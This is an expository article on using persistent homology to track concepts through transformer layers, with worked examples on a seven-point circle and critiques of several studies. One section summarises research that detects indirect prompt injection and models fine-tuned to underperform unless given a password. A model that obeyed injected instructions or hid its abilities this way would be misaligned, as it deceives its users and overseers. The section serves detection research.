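# Persistent homology of transformer activations as a way to track concepts across layers

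## Activations, trajectories and the counting of holes

Persistent homology is a method for describing the shape of a set of points. It counts the clusters, loops and cavities that the points form, and measures the range of distances over which each one exists. The method belongs to topological data analysis, a field that Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, date from two papers of 2002 and 2005. Researchers have since applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. At every layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers for each input. Each list is a point in space, so a few hundred inputs give a few hundred points per layer. These points may form a shape, but whether it matches something a person could name in the inputs, such as the weekday a sentence mentions, and whether it lasts from one layer to the next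 are open questions.

### From text to points

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In models with seven or eight billion parameters $d$ is typically 4,096. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta. At each position a layer computes two updates. Attention brings in information from the vectors at other positions (only earlier ones, in models that write from left to right), and a feed-forward network then works on the vector at that position alone. The layer adds both updates to the vector it received:

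$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention and $m^{(\ell)}$ from the feed-forward network. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer.

The activation trajectory of an input $i$ is the sequence $x_i^{(0)}, x_i^{(1)}, \dots, x_i^{(L)}$ of its activations at a fixed token position, from the first layer to the last. The point cloud at layer $\ell$ is the set $X^{(\ell)} = \{x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_N^{(\ell)}\}$ of the activations of $N$ inputs at that layer. As $\ell$ increases, each point in the cloud moves along its own trajectory.

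In a small example from *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) gave a model twelve prompts, each asking which month comes four months after a named one. They read the activations at the name of the month and at the last word before the answer, which gave a cloud of twelve points per layer for each position. The first cloud shows how the model represents the month it has just read, and the second shows what it represents when it is about to answer. Their main experiments used the last token of each text, with 500 texts at a time, because the model predicts the next token from that position and attention has by then given it access to the whole text. They read the vectors at the model's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, so the distances in their clouds are not quite those of the raw residual stream.

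Gardinazzi and colleagues also point out that the model processes each prompt separately. The activations for the twelve months do not interact inside the network. Any shape they form is a property of the collection a researcher assembled, and choosing different prompts can change that shape even if the model stays the same.

Other researchers build the cloud differently. *TIPS* (2026) uses all the tokens of a single question at one layer, and *TGO-IV* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) also uses clouds of tokens, which it compares across layers. A loop in such a cloud describes how words are arranged within a text, whereas a loop in a cloud of last tokens describes how many texts are arranged relative to each other. The meaning of "trajectory" also varies. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) builds a cloud from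 the last tokens of 750 prompts, but its trajectories run over successive stages of training at a fixed layer.

### Why a concept might have a shape

The days of the week form a cycle, with Sunday coming after Saturday and before Monday. If a model places the activations for neighbouring days near each other, the seven activations may form a ring. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that a circular arrangement of data can be a sign of something periodic.

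Topology suits this idea because it ignores stretching and bending. It treats a circle and an ellipse as the same shape but the digits 0 and 8 as different, since no stretching turns one loop into two. Layers of a network stretch and turn the cloud, so a method that relied on exact distances would detect a change at every layer.

The hypothesis is that the cloud at some layer has the shape of the concept, and that this shape can be followed through depth. These two parts can fail separately. Even if both hold, the model may not use the ring when it answers. Raw activations may also be a poor starting point. The same essay reports that unprocessed activations of language models gave limited insight, and that topology helped only after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, had broken the activations into simpler parts.

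### Cycles that enclose something

A finite set of points has no interesting topology of its own. Seven points on a circle, for example, are seven separate components with no loop. To get a shape, one has to join nearby points, and the standard way is to build a simplicial complex. This is a collection of vertices, edges, filled triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts, which are all called simplices. A simplex with $p+1$ vertices is a $p$-simplex. If the complex contains a simplex, it must also contain every face of that simplex, so a filled triangle comes with its three edges and three vertices.

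Homology then uses linear algebra to find the holes. *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2015) presents a version in which all counting is modulo 2. A $p$-chain is any set of $p$-simplices, and the sum of two chains is the set of simplices that occur in exactly one of them. The boundary map $\partial_p$ sends each $p$-simplex to the sum of its faces one dimension down, so an edge maps to its two endpoints and a triangle to its three edges. A cycle is a chain whose boundary is zero, such as edges that form a closed ring.

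Every boundary is itself a cycle. The three edges of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, so each corner occurs twice and cancels. But some cycles are not the boundary of anything in the complex, and these are the ones that go round a hole. Hence the definition of the $p$th homology group, cycles modulo boundaries, and of the Betti number $\beta_p$, which is its dimension:

$$H_p = \ker \partial_p \,/\, \operatorname{im} \partial_{p+1}, \qquad \beta_p = \dim \ker \partial_p - \dim \operatorname{im} \partial_{p+1}.$$

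Otter and colleagues give a complex whose Betti numbers can be computed by hand. It has five vertices $a, b, c, d, e$, five edges $ab, ac, ad, bc, cd$, and one filled triangle $abc$. No edge connects $e to the other vertices, so there are two components and $\beta_0 = 2$. The loops $abc$ and $acd$ generate the space of edge cycles, which has dimension 2. Loop $abc$ is a boundary because its triangle is filled, while $acd$ encloses a hole, so $\beta_1 = 2 - 1 = 1$.

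The longer route $a, b, c, d$ also goes around the hole. It uses different edges from $acd$, but the two routes differ exactly by the boundary of the filled triangle, so they are the same element of $H_1$. Each is a representative cycle of the hole. The distinction between a hole and its representative cycles causes trouble later, because software that returns a cycle returns only one of many for the same hole.

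| Shape | $\beta_0$ (components) | $\beta_1$ (loops) | $\beta_2$ (cavities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. One of its loops runs the long way round the ring, the other runs round the tube, and the surface encloses one cavity. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) uses the torus to show why homology counts loops modulo boundaries. Two rings round the tube at different places share no edges, but they count as one loop because together they bound the cylinder between them.

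### From one complex to a barcode

Any single distance threshold for joining points is arbitrary, so persistent homology uses all of them. Most of the work on activations uses the Vietoris-Rips filtration. At each scale $\varepsilon \ge 0$, we draw an edge between two points whenever their distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then fill a triangle whenever all three of its edges are present, a tetrahedron whenever all six are, and so on in higher dimensions. Increasing $\varepsilon$ adds simplices and never removes any, so the complexes form a nested sequence $K_0 \subseteq K_1 \subseteq \dots$, called a filtration.

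Because the complexes are nested, we can follow a hole from one scale to a larger one. Every cycle in a smaller complex $K$ is also a cycle in a larger complex $L$, though it may have been filled in there. The number of holes of dimension $p$ that are present in $K$ and still open in $L$ is the rank of the map $H_p(K) \to H_p(L)$. *New persistent chain spaces* (2026) calls this number the persistent Betti number and notes that the table of these numbers reduces to a list of intervals $[b, d)$, one per hole. In this list, called the barcode, each interval runs from the scale $b$ at which the hole appears (its birth) to the scale $d$ at which it closes or merges with an older one (its death). A persistence diagram plots each interval as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis, so a hole with a long bar lies far above the diagonal.

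Papers define "scale" differently. Otter and colleagues and Malhotra and colleagues use the distance between two points, but some others, including Gardinazzi and colleagues, use the radius of a ball around each point. Two balls of equal radius touch when the radius is half the distance between the points, so using the radius halves every birth and death value. Researchers also choose how to measure distance, usually Euclidean for activations, and Chazal and Michel warn that this choice can determine whether an interesting feature appears at all.

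### Seven points on a circle

Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 can represent an idealised week. The straight-line distance between two points $k$ steps apart round the circle is $2\sin(k\pi/7)$. Only three distances occur, so the complex changes three times.

| Scale $\varepsilon$ | Edges | Filled triangles | $(\beta_0, \beta_1, \beta_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | (7, 0, 0) |
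| 0.868 to 1.564 | 7 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | 14 | 7 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1.950 and above | 21 | 35 | (1, 0, 0) |

At scale $2\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.868$, each day joins its two neighbours. The seven components merge into one, and the loop is born as the ring closes.

At $2\sin(2\pi/7) \approx 1.564$, edges appear between days two steps apart, and with them the seven triangles of three consecutive days. Neighbouring triangles share an edge, and the seven together form a Möbius band with the hole still in the middle. Each two-step edge lies in exactly one triangle, so the boundary of any non-empty selection of these triangles contains at least one two-step edge. The original ring consists only of one-step edges, so it is not a boundary.

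The last seven edges, between days three steps apart, appear at $2\sin(3\pi/7) \approx 1.950$. Every pair is now joined and every triangle is filled. With the days numbered 0 to 6, five triangles fan out from day 0: 012, 023, 034, 045 and 056. In the sum of their boundaries, the inner edges 02, 03, 04 and 05 each occur twice and cancel, leaving only the ring. The ring is therefore a boundary, so the loop dies at this scale. Geometrically, the loop is filled when a triangle first covers the centre of the circle, and with seven equally spaced points every such triangle has a side of three steps.

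The barcode has one bar in dimension 1, $[0.868, 1.950)$, with length 1.082. In dimension 0, seven bars start at 0; six end at 0.868 and one never ends. A general theorem in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) confirms that, for seven points, the complex has the topology of a circle when edges span one or two steps and that of a single point when they span three.

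Their results also show how the numbers depend on the sample. For the complete circle, the loop disappears once the scale reaches a third of the circumference, measured along the arc. In straight-line distance that is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.732$, the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The loop lasts until 1.950 for seven points, which contain no equilateral triangle, and from 0.518 to 1.732 for twelve points, which do. At 1.732, however, the twelve-point complex acquires three cavities that last until 1.932, although a circle has no cavity. These cavities are a by-product of the Vietoris-Rips rule, and a cavity in the barcode of a real cloud could be one too.

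Removing a point has a larger effect. Without Sunday, the ring does not close until Saturday and Monday join at 1.564, and the bar shrinks from 1.082 to 0.386. A researcher who saw only the shorter bar might dismiss it, because researchers usually read long bars as structure and short ones as noise. Otter and colleagues call this reading widespread but not correct in general.

### Two meanings of "persistent"

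Within a single layer, the length of a bar measures persistence in scale, which is how far one can raise the distance threshold before the hole closes. Work on transformers also uses "persistence" for depth, the number of successive layers in which a hole exists. Gardinazzi and colleagues use the layer number instead of distance as the parameter. A short interval then means that points changed neighbours between adjacent layers, which is information about the model and not a reason to discard the hole.

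A loop can persist strongly in scale yet last for only a single layer in depth. Suppose that layer 10 places the seven weekdays around a circle in calendar order, and layer 11 places them around the same circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Both layers have the bar $[0.868, 1.950)$, because a barcode does not record which point is which day. But just above 0.868 the two complexes share no edges, so the loop in layer 11 is a different loop from the one in layer 10.

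Suppose instead that layer 11 keeps the calendar order but doubles every distance. The bar moves to $[1.736, 3.900)$, but each day keeps the same neighbours, so it is reasonable to call this the same loop. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, however, the ring appears in layer 10 but layer 11 has only seven isolated points. Gardinazzi and colleagues instead join each point to a set number of nearest neighbours, and with two neighbours per point the ring appears in both layers. Because edges can vanish as well as appear between layers, the complexes no longer form a nested sequence. Tracking a hole through them requires zigzag persistence, an extension of the method that allows for these removals.

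## One barcode per layer

The simplest way to follow a point cloud through a network is to compute one barcode per layer and measure how much the barcodes differ. This method treats each layer separately, so it doesn't require matching holes in one layer to holes in the next. The barcodes depend on choices made before the topological analysis: which vectors to use as points, how to measure the distance between them, and how many points to use relative to the number of dimensions.

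### What one point stands for

If the cloud consists of last tokens, each point represents a whole prompt. A loop is then a closed chain of prompts, each near the next, around an empty region. A periodic concept such as the weekday would produce a loop, but concepts that aren't periodic, such as language and politeness, can too. Suppose a set of prompts passes gradually from English to French, then from polite to rude, then back to English and finally back to polite. These prompts could trace the edge of a square. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) used clouds of last tokens to compare ordinary prompts with prompts that contain an attack, and Malhotra and colleagues used them to follow models through fine-tuning.

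If the cloud consists of all the tokens of one input, each point represents a word or, in a vision model, an image patch. A loop might then appear because the text returns at the end to its opening subject, or because of how the model encodes word positions. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, used the words of single sentences, and Kapil and Upla used the patches of a single image. Connecting such a loop with a concept would require finding similar loops in many inputs.

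The points could also be the successive layers of a single activation trajectory. For Llama 3 8B this gives 33 points, counting the input embedding. A loop would mean that the activation moved away from some value and came back near it by another route. Each layer adds its update to a running sum, so a loop would require later layers to cancel much of what earlier layers added. This cloud also includes every layer, so it yields one barcode per input and no separate barcodes to compare across layers.

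For other models, the points can represent other kinds of input. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) mostly used images with known labels. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions about tables, where each point represents a table row.

| Study | One point | Points per cloud | What joins points | Holes counted |
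|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitz and colleagues | word in a sentence | length of the sentence | growing balls | loops, cavities and higher |
| Kapil and Upla | image patch | 197 | Euclidean distance | components, loops, cavities |
| Fay and colleagues | prompt | 4,096 | Euclidean distance | components, loops |
| Malhotra and colleagues | prompt | 160 | Euclidean distance | components, loops |
| Athreya and Rosen | labelled image | 200 | cosine distance | components |
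| Hu and Ghelichi | table row | 300 or 5,000 | four nearest neighbours | components, loops |

### Length and direction

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance $\|x-y\|$. Cosine distance is $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors as seen from the origin. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 the two are closely related:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta).$$

Cosine distance therefore adds edges in the same order as Euclidean distance on vectors rescaled to length 1. The holes are the same, but a Euclidean bar $[b,d)$ becomes $[b^2/2,\,d^2/2)$ in cosine distance. The idealised week, seven points on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, has the bar $[0.868, 1.950)$ in Euclidean distance and $[0.377, 1.901)$ in cosine distance. The choice between the two distances depends on whether activation lengths should count.

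Cosine distance ignores vector length, which can destroy a loop. Suppose a ring lies in a plane through the origin, with the origin outside the ring. Its near and far sides lie in the same directions from the origin, so cosine distance collapses the ring into an arc.

Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default. They argue that the direction of an activation carries most of its meaning, and that Euclidean distances in many dimensions fall within a narrow range while cosine distances remain stable. The second argument is weak, because cosine distances also fall within a narrow range. Two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so nearly all cosine distances between such vectors are close to 1.

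A better reason to discard length is that it tends to grow with depth, since the residual stream is a running sum. If a layer doubles every activation, all Euclidean births and deaths double, while the cosine barcode stays the same. Fay and colleagues used Euclidean distance, and some of their numbers may reflect this growth. In Llama 3 8B, loops appeared at a larger scale for attacked prompts than for ordinary ones. The gap in mean birth was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.32 at layer 16, 0.99 at layer 24 and 18.3 at layer 32. A change of units could also widen the gap 300-fold, so the increase does not mean that the shapes differ 300 times as much. Ratios of death to birth avoid this problem because they don't depend on scale. The week's loop dies at 2.25 times its birth scale whatever the size of the circle. Fay and colleagues include such ratios among their statistics.

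Dividing by overall length does not help if a few coordinates grow much faster than the rest, since those coordinates then dominate both kinds of distance. Mahalanobis distance, which Athreya and Rosen's software also offers, corrects for this by rescaling each direction according to the spread of the data. However, it requires inverting the sample covariance matrix, which is possible only with more points than dimensions, so two hundred images are too few for a layer with several hundred dimensions.

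### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Small errors in each coordinate add up. If every coordinate of every point carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared distance between points $i$ and $j$ in $d$ dimensions becomes

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2 + 2d\sigma^2.$$

The added term is the same for every pair, so it makes near and far points look alike. In the example of the seven weekdays, with $\sigma = 0.1$, a tenth of the circle's radius, the noise adds a harmless 0.06 to each squared distance in three dimensions, but 82 in 4,096 dimensions.

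| Noise $\sigma$ in 4,096 dimensions | Approximate bar of the week | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[0.87, 1.95)$ | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | $[4.61, 4.93)$ | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | $[9.09, 9.26)$ | 0.17 |

These bars are computed as if the noise contributed exactly its expected amount to every pair. At $\sigma = 0.1$, however, the squared distances fluctuate by about 1.8, while the gap between the squared distances of one-step and two-step neighbours is only 1.7. Edges will therefore often appear in the wrong order, and triangles may fill the ring before it has closed. The loop may then be missing from the barcode even though the circle is still there.

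Noise also creates loops. As a control, Malhotra and colleagues generated a cloud of random points from a Gaussian distribution, with the same number of points and dimensions as their activation clouds. It had about 238 loops. They also computed its persistence entropy, which measures how evenly the total length of the bars divides among them:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to bar $i$. For components the random cloud gave about 5.07. A cloud of 160 points, the size they used, has 159 finite bars in dimension 0, and the largest entropy that 159 bars can have is $\ln 159 \approx 5.07$. The bars were thus almost equal in length, as one would expect when all distances bunch together. The fine-tuned models gave similar values, so this statistic alone could not distinguish a trained model from noise.

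Having few points is a separate problem. Kapil and Upla had 197 tokens in 384 dimensions, and they warn that complexes built on so few points do not faithfully reconstruct the underlying manifold, the smooth shape the points might come from. The problem gets worse as the dimension of that shape increases. For a single loop, 197 points are plenty, but they give only about 14 points per side for a two-dimensional sheet and fewer than three per side for a five-dimensional shape.

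A common response is to reduce the dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. If the week's circle lies within the ten leading directions, keeping only those ten reduces the added term at $\sigma = 0.1$ from 82 to about 0.2. But a small weekday ring in a cloud of varied prompts may lie in the low-variance directions that PCA discards. Projection can also create a false loop. One turn of a spiral staircase is an open curve, but it looks like a closed circle from above. Kapil and Upla avoid projection because it distorts the distances the barcode depends on. Athreya and Rosen use PCA to draw their pictures but compute the clusters in the full space.

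Another approach measures distance through a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours. Geodesic distance, one of the options in Athreya and Rosen's software, is the length of the shortest path through this graph. It follows curved shapes, but a single stray edge can create a shortcut across a loop. Spectral distances use the whole graph. Diffusion distance, for example, compares where random walks from two points tend to end up, so one stray edge matters less. But the graph is built from the noisy distances, so if most of the nearest neighbours are wrong, no distance along the graph can recover the loop.

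### How far apart are two barcodes?

Two layers rarely have the same number of bars, so comparing their barcodes requires a rule for the ones left over. The standard rule pairs bars from the two barcodes and shrinks any unpaired bar to nothing. The distance between paired bars $[b,d)$ and $[b',d')$ is $\max(|b-b'|, |d-d'|)$, the larger of the shifts in birth and death. For an unpaired bar, the distance is half its length, because its birth and death can meet in the middle. In a persistence diagram, shrinking a bar to nothing moves its point to the diagonal.

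Write $\gamma$ for one such matching and $c_\gamma(x)$ for the cost of each move $x$ in it. The bottleneck distance takes the most expensive single move and chooses the matching that makes it as small as possible:

$$d_B(D_1,D_2) = \min_\gamma \, \max_x \, c_\gamma(x).$$

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ adds up all the moves:

$$W_p(D_1,D_2) = \min_\gamma \Big( \sum_x c_\gamma(x)^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

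Suppose that one layer has the two bars $[1, 4)$ and $[2, 2.6)$, and the next layer has the single bar $[1.2, 4.5)$. The best matching pairs the two long bars, at a cost of $\max(0.2, 0.5) = 0.5$, and shrinks the short one at a cost of 0.3. This gives

$$d_B = 0.5, \qquad W_1 = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, \qquad W_2 = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.58.$$

Suppose the first layer also has a hundred noise bars of length 0.1, each with a removal distance of 0.05. The bottleneck distance stays at 0.5, while $W_1$ rises from 0.8 to 5.8 and $W_2$ from 0.58 to 0.77. In a cloud with hundreds of accidental loops, $W_1$ may mostly measure noise. The bottleneck distance has the opposite weakness, since it ignores everything except the largest change.

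Both distances also depend on scale. When the week's circle doubles in size, its bar changes from $[0.868, 1.950)$ to $[1.736, 3.900)$. Pairing the old bar with the new one moves an endpoint by 1.950, whereas shrinking both bars to zero length moves each endpoint by at most 1.082. The bottleneck distance is therefore 1.082, and the optimal matching does not pair the old loop with its enlarged copy.

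Other summaries turn the barcode into a function or a list of numbers. A Betti curve $\beta_p(\varepsilon)$ gives the number of holes of dimension $p$ that exist at each scale. For the bars $[1,4)$ and $[2,2.6)$ it equals 2 between 2 and 2.6, and 1 over the rest of the interval from 1 to 4. A persistence landscape replaces each bar with a triangular peak,

$$\Lambda_{[b,d)}(t) = \max\big(0, \min(t-b,\, d-t)\big),$$

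and its $k$th function $\lambda_k(t)$ takes the $k$th highest peak at each scale. At $t = 2.3$, the example has $\lambda_1 = 1.3$ from the long bar and $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ from the short one. Landscapes are convenient for statistics because one can average them over many samples, which has no obvious equivalent for lists of bars. Fay and colleagues and Malhotra and colleagues instead reduce each barcode to 41 numbers, such as the number of loops, their mean birth and their entropy.

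### Early counts in recurrent networks and transformers

Fitz and colleagues wanted to know whether language models develop holes as they learn. They sampled 2,000 sentences at each stage of training and reduced the barcode of each sentence to a single number, which they call perforation:

$$\phi = \beta_1 \ln 2 + \beta_2 \ln 3 + \beta_3 \ln 5 + \dots$$

The weights are the logarithms of successive primes, so that one can recover all the Betti numbers by factorising $e^\phi$.

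The main experiments used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state forward. On English, German and Japanese, the average perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens during training. A value of 15 would correspond to about 22 loops if there were no higher-dimensional holes. The perforation of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero within the first 20 passes through the data. Neither trend appeared in networks trained on sentences of randomly chosen words, even when the words had their natural frequencies. The holes in the LSTMs therefore depended on some structure in real language beyond word frequency.

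In a Pythia transformer with 70 million parameters, by contrast, perforation dropped early in training and then stayed below 2 in all six blocks, which allows for two loops, or one loop and one cavity. Convolutional networks, which connect each word only to nearby ones, reached 3 to 6 in their middle layers. Fitz and colleagues suggest that a transformer's dense connections fill in the holes, but this is a guess based on three architectures that differ in many other ways.

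Perforation also weights short-lived loops the same as loops that last over a wide range of scales. The low values for transformers have little bearing on the weekday hypothesis, because each cloud holds the words of one sentence and the hypothesis concerns a loop across many prompts.

### Ordinary and poisoned prompts

Fay and colleagues applied the method to six models, from Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters to Llama 3 70B. Their data came from more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with retrieved text. In the poisoned examples, the retrieved text contains hidden instructions meant to divert the model from the request, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. For each layer they studied, they drew 64 subsamples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, each containing 4,096 activations, and computed a barcode for every subsample.

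Poisoned clouds generally had fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. In Mistral 7B at layer 16, clean subsamples had on average about 155 more loops than poisoned ones. But at the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the poisoned clouds had 136 more loops than the clean ones, and in Llama 3 70B neither kind consistently had more across layers. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern "topological compression", although the poisoned points lie farther apart than the clean ones.

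Size could explain part of this pattern. Enlarging a cloud uniformly makes its loops appear later and last longer but doesn't change their number, so the loop count is better evidence of a change in shape than the births or lengths. Yet the most informative statistic in their analysis of Mistral was the mean death of the components. These deaths are the edge lengths of the shortest network that connects all the points, so their mean measures how far apart neighbouring activations are. A simple measure of spread might capture much of the same difference.

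A logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly at every layer tested. Two features of the design make this result less striking. First, the classifier labelled sets of 4,096 activations, whereas the linear methods in the comparison labelled single activations. One of those methods, linear discriminant analysis, still reached 99.5% at layer 1 and 100% from layer 8 onwards. Second, the subsamples overlap heavily. Drawing 64 sets of 4,096 requires about 262,000 activations per class, several times the size of the whole collection, so the training and test sets shared many inputs. Malhotra and colleagues found that treating overlapping subsamples as independent greatly inflates statistical significance.

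To see whether a different attack produces the same pattern, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The Llama 3 results matched the earlier pattern well. Without the password, there were fewer loops at every layer, and they appeared at larger scales. In Mistral, the scales matched the earlier pattern only at the early layers. From layer 16 onwards, loops appeared at larger scales with the password than without it, and the difference was 14.6 at the last layer.

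They also built a different kind of cloud from one input at a time. Each coordinate of the activation becomes a point in the plane, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at the next layer on the vertical axis. For Mistral this gives 4,096 points in two dimensions, so thin sampling is much less of a concern. The total length of the loops started higher and fell in deeper layers with clean prompts, but started lower and rose with poisoned ones, and the two diverged around layer 12. The difference vanished when they shuffled the coordinates, which shows that it depends on the pairing between layers. A loop in this plane is a pattern among coordinates, so it cannot represent an arrangement of prompts. Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret any of their loops.

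### Barcodes during training

Malhotra and colleagues, who compared stages of training at a fixed layer, avoided much of the change of scale between layers. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. They divided their 750 test prompts into three clouds of 250, one for each kind of prompt, and drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each. Their measure of change is the Wasserstein distance $v_t$ of order 2 between the loop barcodes at consecutive checkpoints. To measure how early the change happens, they computed the share that falls in the first third of training:

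$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \le T/3} v_t}{\sum_t v_t}.$$

This share was significantly larger than in randomly reordered checkpoints for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the runs for three models with three random seeds and found the same rise and fall. The early burst therefore seems real. It did not depend on what the models were learning, since the helpful, harmless and mixed runs were statistically indistinguishable during it, with $p$-values of 0.92 or more. They report larger differences by the end of training, but with only one run for each kind of data and no valid significance test.

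They also asked whether simpler measurements would reveal as much. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and its mean pairwise distance all detected the burst. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the variance had returned to baseline by about step 35, while the Wasserstein distance remained elevated. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects continuing changes that the other measures miss. Small shifts in many accidental loops could also add up to an elevated distance. Their random cloud gives the number of such loops, but not how large the Wasserstein distance would be if its points moved slightly. Moving the random points by the same amounts as the activations would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

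Kapil and Upla compared barcodes across both layers and training. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and followed the 197 tokens of one image. The bottleneck distance between neighbouring layers fell during training, though peaks remained around layers 3, 10 and 12. The Wasserstein distance also fell and varied more smoothly with depth. Loops were few and short-lived, and the components merged at ever smaller scales.

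From this they propose that representations undergo "progressive topological stabilization". But the components may merge earlier simply because the cloud shrank. Shrinking the clouds by half also halves the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances between layers, even if the shapes differ as much as before. Their account also relies on cavities that form midway through training and later disappear, but the curves they describe show almost no cavities at any stage. Such a pattern is hard to distinguish from chance with a single image.

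### Keeping track of the labels

A statistic such as the mean death of the components does not record which inputs belong together. Athreya and Rosen keep this information by restricting themselves to dimension 0, where every hole is a cluster with identifiable members. They ask how well the clusters at a given scale match known classes. For clusters $C_k$ and classes $T_j$ over $N$ points, they define

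$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_k \cap T_j|, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |T_j \cap C_k|.$$

Purity is low when clusters mix classes, and homogeneity is low when a class is spread over several clusters. One experiment followed 200 test images, 20 from each of ten classes, through a vision transformer that sorts images into those classes. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Over the same span, the number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33.

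A homogeneity of 0.05 means that every image is its own cluster, which partly reflects how they choose the scale. They pick the one that maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Two hundred separate points have a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.05, which gives a score of 0.715, so any real grouping has to beat that score to be chosen. A middle layer may thus contain some class structure and still have a homogeneity of 0.05. Homogeneity rises sharply at layer 10 because the classes are then separated well enough to beat 0.715, but they may have begun to separate earlier.

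The method did reveal a change that was less visible in the model's accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen stored the model's weights with less numerical precision, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

They leave out loops, arguing that a loop would describe the shape of a single class and not the separation between classes. The days of the week are a counterexample. If each day is a class, the ring describes how the seven classes are arranged relative to one another. Clusters alone would show seven separate groups but not their order.

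Hu and Ghelichi tested whether topology can indicate when a model's answers are unreliable. They studied TabPFN, a transformer that receives a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. They generated tables whose rows lie on known shapes, including circles, tori and knots, so that they knew the true probability of each label. Their main set has 180 runs, one for each combination of six shapes, six levels of difficulty and five random seeds. They used zigzag persistence to follow the rows through 12 layers, so their bars measure persistence across layers.

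In a further 45 runs on circles, each with 5,000 test rows, the number of component bars rose with the model's error (rank correlation 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation for the total persistence of loops was only 0.52. Hu and Ghelichi attribute the weaker correlation to a limit on the number of loops. A graph in which each of $N$ points has four neighbours can contain only about $3N$ independent loops, and dense point clouds approach this limit even at low difficulty.

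These correlations combine runs that range from very easy to very hard. Hu and Ghelichi raised the difficulty by adding noise and irrelevant columns and by distorting the shapes. These changes can break up the cloud and also cause errors, so the correlation across all levels could be high even if the barcode carried no information about errors at any one level.

### Equal barcodes from different loops

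All of these comparisons can fail as they did for the reordered week, because a barcode does not record which input each point represents. Seven weekdays can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances between the barcodes of any two orders are zero.

The loops need not involve the same inputs. Suppose that a cloud contains some prompts about the seven days of the week and others about seven colours. At one layer the days form a ring and the colours form a tight cluster. At the next layer the two groups have swapped places, so the colours form the ring. The barcodes are identical, even though a loop of colours has replaced the loop of days. To detect the change, a method has to track which point belongs to which input and check whether the cycle around the hole in one layer still goes around a hole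 in the next.

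## Following holes from layer to layer with zigzag persistence

Zigzag persistence can distinguish a loop of days from a loop of colours because it keeps each point's label and tracks each hole from one complex to the next. Carlsson and de Silva introduced it in 2010 for sequences of complexes that lose simplices as well as gain them. Gardinazzi and colleagues apply it to the layers of a language model.

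### A complex for each layer and one between each pair

At each layer, Gardinazzi and colleagues join every prompt to its $k$ nearest neighbours. They then fill in every clique (a set of prompts in which all pairs are joined) of up to five prompts. The result is a complex $K_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, which can have holes of dimension 0 to 3.

Two adjacent layers usually have complexes of which neither contains the other. The simplices they share form a smaller complex, the intersection, which lies inside both. Placing one between each pair of layers gives the zigzag:

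$$K_0 \supseteq K_0 \cap K_1 \subseteq K_1 \supseteq K_1 \cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq \dots$$

A cycle in $K_0 \cap K_1$ is also a cycle in both $K_0$ and $K_1$. If it goes around a hole in both, the two layers share that hole. In the sequence, layer $\ell$ is at position $2\ell$ and the intersections are at odd positions. The 12 layers that Hu and Ghelichi studied in TabPFN give 23 positions, and 32 layers give 63.

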